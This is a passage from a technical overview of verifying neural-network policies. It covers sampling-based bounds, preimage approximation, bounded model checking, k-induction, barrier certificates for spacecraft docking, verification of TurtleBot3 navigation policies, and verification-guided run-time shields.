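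In a test on digit classifiers, $p$ was 0.01, which gives 99% confidence for a single bound, and the average margin was about 8% to 10% of the sampled bound. To reach 99% confidence for a network with 1,000 hidden nodes, $p$ would have to be 0.000005, which makes the margin about 2,000 times as wide.

A second theorem in the paper replaces the assumption about the distribution with a known limit on how steeply a node's value can change. The number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. On a region of volume 1, finding a value within a tenth of the steepness limit of the node's true minimum, with 99% confidence, takes about 87,000 samples for five inputs and $2 \times 10^{17}$ for 16. These figures are too low if the minimum is at a corner of the region, because the formula is based on the volume of a full ball around the minimum, and only part of that ball lies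 inside the region.

On two image benchmarks from the 2022 competition, α,β-CROWN left eight of 96 queries undecided, but with sampled ranges it decided all of them. Its total time fell from 1,554 to 409 seconds on one benchmark and from 1,430 to 426 seconds on the other. All eight additional verdicts were UNSAT, and an UNSAT verdict can be wrong if a sampled range is too narrow. The paper reports at least 99% confidence in these results, which depends on the assumptions above.

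### Preimage approximation

A preimage is the set of inputs that lead to a given kind of output, such as the violating inputs or the inputs for which a policy chooses a particular action. The tool PREMAP uses guaranteed bounds to fill a preimage with simple shapes, so every input in those shapes belongs to the preimage. It uses sampling only to estimate how much of the preimage the shapes cover. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends PREMAP to convolutional networks and to attacks in which stickers or lighting hide part of an image.

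RF-ProVe, which Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) present in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, allows a small error in order to produce shorter lists. They developed it partly because ε-ProVe can produce thousands of fragments and run out of memory. RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random inputs and trains many small decision trees on them. Each tree divides the region into boxes, and RF-ProVe selects the boxes whose labelled inputs are all in the preimage. It then tests a selected box on 1,379 new samples, the number given by Wilks's formula, and discards the box if any sample falls outside the preimage.

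The table shows results for two control tasks, with target coverages of 75% for LunarLander and 90% for DubinsRejoin. The error is the share of listed inputs that don't belong to the preimage.

| Task | Method | Boxes | Coverage | Error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
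| DubinsRejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| DubinsRejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| DubinsRejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

Without the test on new samples, RF-ProVe's error rose to about 3.5% on both tasks. RF-ProVe skips this test when a box already contains at least 1,379 of the original samples. Those samples are not an independent check, because the tree selected the box for containing only suitable samples, so skipping the test weakens the guarantee. With the test used in this way, the measured errors still stayed below the 0.5% limit.

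### Rates for unevenly distributed inputs

All these methods give every input in the region equal weight. Other methods start from a probability distribution over the inputs and calculate how likely the network is to satisfy the property. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) adapts branch-and-bound to this problem. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then divides the region along it. The method returns a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output and narrows it step by step.

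*BaB-prob* (2025) splits on ReLUs and checks whether the probability reaches a required level. It estimates the probability of each branch from 100,000 samples, so its verdicts are statistical. In its experiments, a verdict counts as a success even if the confidence falls short of the intended 99.99%. For a policy, any such method also needs a realistic input distribution.

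## What do the tools show about an agent that acts over many steps?

A policy can make a sensible decision at every step and still never reach its goal. Suppose an agent moves along a line towards a target at 0 in steps of 0.5. At position $x$, its policy network scores "left" as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and "right" as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so a verifier can prove that the agent moves towards the target from every position other than 0. But an agent that starts at 0.25 moves to $-0.25$, then back to 0.25, and so on forever.

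The proof is correct, but it treats every input separately. To find the loop, a verifier also needs a model of how each action changes the next input.

### Unrolling

The most direct method, called unrolling, is to put several copies of the policy network into one query, one for each step. Extra constraints describe how the state changes from one copy to the next. Let $T(x_i, x_{i+1})$ mean that the agent's action in state $x_i$ can lead to state $x_{i+1}$. A violation at the $k$-th state is then a solution of

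$$
I(x_1) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i, x_{i+1}) \;\wedge\; B(x_k),
$$

where $I$ describes the starting states and $B$ the bad ones. To check that the agent never returns to the same state after $k$ steps, one replaces the last condition with $x_{k+1} = x_1$ and adds one more step. For the toy agent and $k = 2$, the query for a left move followed by a right move is

$$
x_1 \ge 0, \quad x_2 = x_1 - 0.5, \quad x_2 \le 0, \quad x_3 = x_2 + 0.5, \quad x_3 = x_1.
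$$

Every $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5 is a solution, so the verdict is SAT. If the policy and its environment are both deterministic, a single return to an earlier state proves that the loop never ends. An UNSAT verdict rules out only loops whose length is $k$ or a divisor of $k$.

Each copy of the network adds more ReLUs, so twelve copies of a policy with 32 ReLUs contain 384, more than an ACAS Xu network has. The ranges computed for one copy also feed into the next, so they become looser with every step.

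Errors in the model of the world grow too. Suppose the model mispredicts each new state by up to $e$, and the system multiplies existing errors by $L$ at every step. After $k$ steps the total error can reach

$$
e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).
$$

With $e$ at 1 cm and 12 steps, this is 12 cm if $L$ is 1 but about 2.6 m if $L$ is 1.5. A query can allow for such errors by accepting any next state within $e$ of the prediction. An UNSAT verdict then covers the real system if $e$ is large enough, but a SAT verdict may describe a run that cannot happen.

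### Proofs without a time limit

Bounded model checking, which unrolls the agent's steps from its starting states, can't rule out a violation after the last unrolled step, but induction can. Checking one step is enough to prove that the toy agent never leaves the interval from $-2$ to $2$. From any position between $0$ and $2$, the agent moves left and ends between $-0.5$ and $1.5$. From any position between $-2$ and $0$, it moves right and ends between $-1.5$ and $0.5$. At $0$ the scores tie, and either move keeps the agent inside the interval. An agent that starts inside the interval therefore never leaves it.

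The interval is an invariant, a set of states that the agent cannot leave once it is inside. If an invariant contains every starting state and no bad state, the agent never reaches a bad state. Checking an invariant requires only one copy of the policy, but finding a useful invariant can be very hard.

A related method, $k$-induction, can prove that something good eventually happens. Suppose we want to prove that the toy agent, starting between $-2$ and 2, eventually comes within 0.5 of the target. The verifier searches for $k$ states in a row that are all farther away than that. For $k = 3$, it finds 2, 1.5, 1. For $k = 4$, it finds none, because the fourth state is at most 0.5 from the target. The agent therefore always comes within 0.5 by its fourth state. If each move can be off by 0.1, the states 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 are possible, and the proof needs $k = 5$.

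A SAT result from $k$-induction is inconclusive, because the good state may come one step later or the sequence may start in a state that the agent never reaches. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presents whiRL 2.0, a tool built on Marabou that handles this by alternating between bounded model checking and $k$-induction. It raises $k$ until one of them gives a conclusive result or time runs out.

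One of whiRL's test cases was Aurora, a policy that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its 30 inputs are three statistics for each of the last ten rate changes, and it has 48 ReLUs. With $k = 2$, whiRL proved within seconds that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions stay excellent. Proving that it eventually lowers the rate if conditions stay poor required $k = 5$ and took about 4.5 hours.

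These proofs don't require a detailed model of the internet, because the properties specify the range of the statistics, and nine of the ten sets of statistics in each input also appear in the next. The proofs apply only as long as network conditions keep the statistics in that range.

Amir and colleagues also used Marabou to find limits on bad behaviour. Aurora sometimes lowers its rate in excellent conditions, so whiRL repeatedly halved a range of possible outputs to find a limit that the reduction never exceeds.

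### Choosing among 780 robot policies

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) applied unrolling to the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that drives to a target without a map, as in the ProVe experiments. Here its policy network has nine inputs: seven laser distances, spaced 30 degrees apart across the half-circle in front of the robot, and the angle and distance to the target. The network has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs, and its three outputs score a 5 cm step forward, a 30-degree left turn and a 30-degree right turn. The robot turns on the spot, so only a step forward can cause a collision.

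The researchers trained policies with three algorithms. DDQN learns to estimate the long-term value of each action, Reinforce adjusts the policy directly, and PPO combines the two ideas. They trained each algorithm with 52 random seeds and kept five policies from different stages of each run, which gave 260 policies per algorithm. All 780 had a success rate of at least 96% in training, so there was no obvious reason to prefer one over another.

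Marabou checked six properties of every policy. Three forbid a step forward when an obstacle is within 18.5 cm of the robot's centre, either straight ahead or 30 degrees to one side, and the other beams show room to turn. The remaining three forbid endless turning on the spot, either in an alternating loop (right, left, then right again) or in a left or right cycle of 12 turns that leaves the robot facing the way it started.

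For the loops, the query has to describe what the sensors show after each turn. This is easy because the angle between the laser beams equals the angle of a turn. If the readings from left to right are $l_1, \dots, l_7$ and the robot turns right, the next readings are

$$
l_2,\; l_3,\; l_4,\; l_5,\; l_6,\; l_7,\; l_8,
$$

and only $l_8$ is new. The target's distance stays the same, and its angle changes by a twelfth of a circle. An alternating loop takes two copies of the network and a cycle takes 12. The 12 copies have 108 inputs between them, but these depend on only 14 numbers: 12 distances around the robot, and the target's distance and angle.

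One-step queries usually took seconds, two-step queries minutes and 12-step queries hours. The table shows how many policies violated each property and, where Marabou did not decide all 260 queries, how many it decided.

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision on the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision on the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
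| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 of 259 |
| Left cycle | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Right cycle | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The two policies that violated none were trained with PPO. Only 12-step queries timed out, but about half of DDQN's did, so its true number of cycles could be much higher.

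The researchers counted a violation only if the wrong action won by a clear margin. For the collision properties, this margin was larger than 75% of the winning margins measured in ordinary runs. The violations they found are therefore not near-ties. The two remaining policies passed, but they might still drive into an obstacle on inputs where "forward" wins by less than this margin.

To choose between those two policies, Amir and colleagues measured how cautious each one was. They used binary search to find the obstacle distance below which each policy never moves forward. One policy could still move forward with an obstacle slightly more than 0.42 m ahead. The other never did so with an obstacle closer than 0.88 m, which could force it to take long detours or keep it from reaching a target near an obstacle.

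Verification also revealed differences between the training algorithms. Sometimes a policy satisfied one of the cycle properties, but a later policy from the same training run violated it. This happened 21 times with DDQN, ten times with Reinforce and once with PPO.

A standard attack that follows the network's gradients was much faster than Marabou but found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations. In tests on a physical robot, policies that Marabou had flagged did collide or get stuck.

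The loop results assume exact 30-degree turns, exact sensor readings and surroundings that don't move. They also assume that the policy always takes the highest-scoring action. Reinforce and PPO normally produce probabilities for each action, and a robot that sampled from these would usually escape a loop eventually. The collision properties need fewer assumptions about movement, but they cover only obstacles that a beam hits. At 18.5 cm, neighbouring beams are almost 10 cm apart, so a table leg could fit between them.

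### Docking a spacecraft

Some tasks take too many steps to unroll. In one standard test problem, a 12 kg spacecraft must dock with another while keeping to a speed limit that gets stricter as it approaches. The policy network receives the spacecraft's position and velocity in two dimensions and sets the thrust in each direction. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) simulated policies of several sizes and found that docking took at least 50 steps on average. The network they eventually used has 40 ReLUs, so unrolling it for 50 steps would require 50 copies with 2,000 ReLUs in total.

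A policy could also reach its target reliably but unsafely. One docked in all 4,000 simulated runs but stayed within the speed limit in only 5% of them.

In a companion study, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, tried $k$-induction. Their equations of motion are linear, so Marabou can include them in a query directly. The distance to the target doesn't shrink at every step, so they chose a weaker property. If the spacecraft is at $(x, y)$ with velocity $(\dot x, \dot y)$, then after some number of steps either

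$$
|x| + |y| \quad\text{or}\quad |\dot x| + |\dot y|
$$

must have fallen by at least a fixed amount. The second sum can't keep falling forever because it is never negative. Sooner or later, then, the first must fall, which means the spacecraft moves closer.

They checked positions up to 25 m from the target in each direction and velocities up to 0.2 m/s. They divided this region into 71 parts, and Marabou proved the property for every part, with $k$ between 1 and 12. Half of the parts took less than two seconds each, but the hardest took over an hour. Parts near the target were generally the most difficult. The original network had failed in many regions for every $k$ they tried, so they had to shrink its hidden layers from 256 nodes to 20 and change the reward so that the spacecraft flew more directly.

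The result proves only that the spacecraft will move closer at some point, not that it will arrive. Mandal and colleagues leave the proof that it keeps getting closer for future work. The argument also applies the property repeatedly, so the spacecraft has to stay inside the region where Marabou checked the property.

In another attempt, the researchers divided the possible states into cells and used Marabou to work out which cells lead to which. If there were no cycles among the cells and no way out of the region, every path would end at the target. But cycles kept appearing, even when the researchers made the cells smaller.

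### Certificates that decrease at every step

Mandal, Amir and colleagues did prove arrival, with the help of a second function $V$ that assigns a number to every state. For two limits $\alpha > \beta$ and some $\varepsilon > 0$, it must satisfy three conditions:

- $V$ is at most $\beta$ in every starting state.
- $V$ is at least $\alpha$ in every unsafe state.
- Wherever $V$ is at most $\beta$ and the agent has not reached its goal, the next step lowers $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$.

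If an agent starts with $V$ at or below $\beta$, $V$ can never rise to $\alpha$, so the agent never enters an unsafe state. If $V$ also has a lowest possible value, it can't fall forever, so the agent must reach its goal.

For the toy agent, $V(x) = |x|$ works. Suppose the goal is to come within 0.5 of the target, the agent starts between $-2$ and 2, and every position at least 3 from the target is unsafe. Then $\beta$ is 2, $\alpha$ is 3, and each step before the goal lowers $V$ by exactly 0.5. This proves both safety and arrival with one copy of the policy, whereas $k$-induction needed several copies to prove arrival alone.

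For the spacecraft, $V$ was another small ReLU network, and the researchers trained it together with the policy. Whenever Marabou found a state that broke one of the conditions, they added nearby states to the training data and trained both networks again.

The basic method succeeded only once in 25 attempts. Fixing the values of $V$ in advance for goal states and unsafe states made it work for starting positions up to 3 m from the target in each direction. To cover more distant starting positions, Mandal and colleagues trained a chain of policies, each with its own $V$. Each policy steers the spacecraft into the region that the previous one can handle. With five policies, the proof covered starting positions up to 11 m away in each direction and took about 5.7 hours to produce.

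The proof covers any number of steps, but it gives no useful bound on how many the agent may take. The guaranteed decrease per step was only $10^{-7}$, so that guarantee alone would allow $V$ to take ten million steps to fall by 1. The decrease is also about the size of a single-precision rounding error, so the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic matters more than usual.

The guarantee assumes that the policy receives the true position and velocity, that the thrusters produce exactly the thrust it outputs, and that the simplified equations of orbital motion are correct. It covers the states at each time step but not between steps.

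### When the dynamics are unknown

Few robots have equations of motion as simple as a spacecraft's. Marzari and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that most verification methods for policies assume known or accurately approximated dynamics. Their overview table lists only three methods that cover more than one step, and they found no standard benchmarks for comparing such methods. Adding random disturbances, other agents or a policy with memory makes verification even harder.

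*ROVER* (2025) checks rules about behaviour over time on black-box policies. One of these policies, for a TurtleBot3 with 24 laser readings, was deliberately left under-trained. A method that doesn't use the network's weights can be applied to almost any policy, but it can't use the bounds and case splits that Marabou's proofs depend on.

### Using unsafe regions at run time

Most policies in these studies broke at least one rule on some inputs. One can still use such a policy by finding those inputs and intervening only when they occur.

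Corsi and colleagues proposed a simple version of this for the Panda robot arm. ProVe stores all the boxes in which the policy breaks a rule, and at every step a controller searches the list for the current input. The arm needs about 0.01 seconds to turn a joint by two degrees. At the low violation rates in their experiments, the search always took less time than that and caused no delay. At a violation rate of about 12%, it took about 1.02 seconds, roughly a hundred times too long.

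The lookup works only if ProVe has found every violation, including any in the thin gaps between its boxes, and the arm also needs a safe alternative when the controller finds a match. For a rule about a single decision, it is simpler for the controller to let the network choose an action and then test whether the rule forbids it for the current input. A list of unsafe regions is more useful when checking an action takes a lot of computation.

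A shield is a separate program that checks each of an agent's actions and replaces those that would break a rule. The rules can cover several steps, such as "never choose the same action three times in a row". In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tested a shield in Particle World, a simple two-dimensional navigation task. The five policies they selected had no collisions in 100 random trials, but verification found unsafe inputs for all five. In further runs without the shield, the policies had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%. The shield prevented every collision and changed only 5% to 11% of the agent's actions, but the agent needed 31 to 40 times as much computing time.

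Their solution is to switch the shield off wherever the policy is provably safe:

1. ε-ProVe, the sampling method for listing safe regions, divides the inputs into boxes that appear safe and boxes that don't.
2. Marabou checks the boxes that appear safe. If it finds a counterexample in one, that box joins the unsafe list.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe boxes, of which there were about 60,000 per policy in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. Some safe inputs end up on the unsafe list, which costs time but doesn't reduce safety.
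4. While the agent is running, the shield checks its actions only when the current input lies in an unsafe box.

Marabou's checks were the slowest part of the preparation, taking 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy. The table shows the shield's effect at run time for five policies on each of two tasks. Computing times are given as multiples of the time without a shield.

| | Particle World | Robot navigation |
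|---|---|---|
| Computing time, shield always on | 31.1 to 40.0 | 4.4 to 4.8 |
| Computing time, shield on only in unsafe boxes | 13.1 to 21.5 | 1.5 to 3.6 |
| Share of steps with the shield on | 29% to 45% | 1% to 62% |
| Computing time saved | 41% to 65% | 20% to 67% |

(For one navigation policy, the paper gives a saving of 71.1%, but the computing times it lists imply about 64%.)

The robot navigation results have a weaker guarantee than the other set. The researchers skipped Marabou's checks to save time and relied on ε-ProVe alone, so the boxes in which the shield stays off are only probably safe.

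Even with Marabou's checks, Corsi and colleagues need a model of the agent's and environment's behavior to build the shield, and they have to express every rule in formal logic. The replacement actions obey these rules but may not be the best ones available. The method also relies on accurate sensors. If a sensor overstates the distance to an obstacle, the input may fall in a safe box, and the shield will stay off when the robot needs it.
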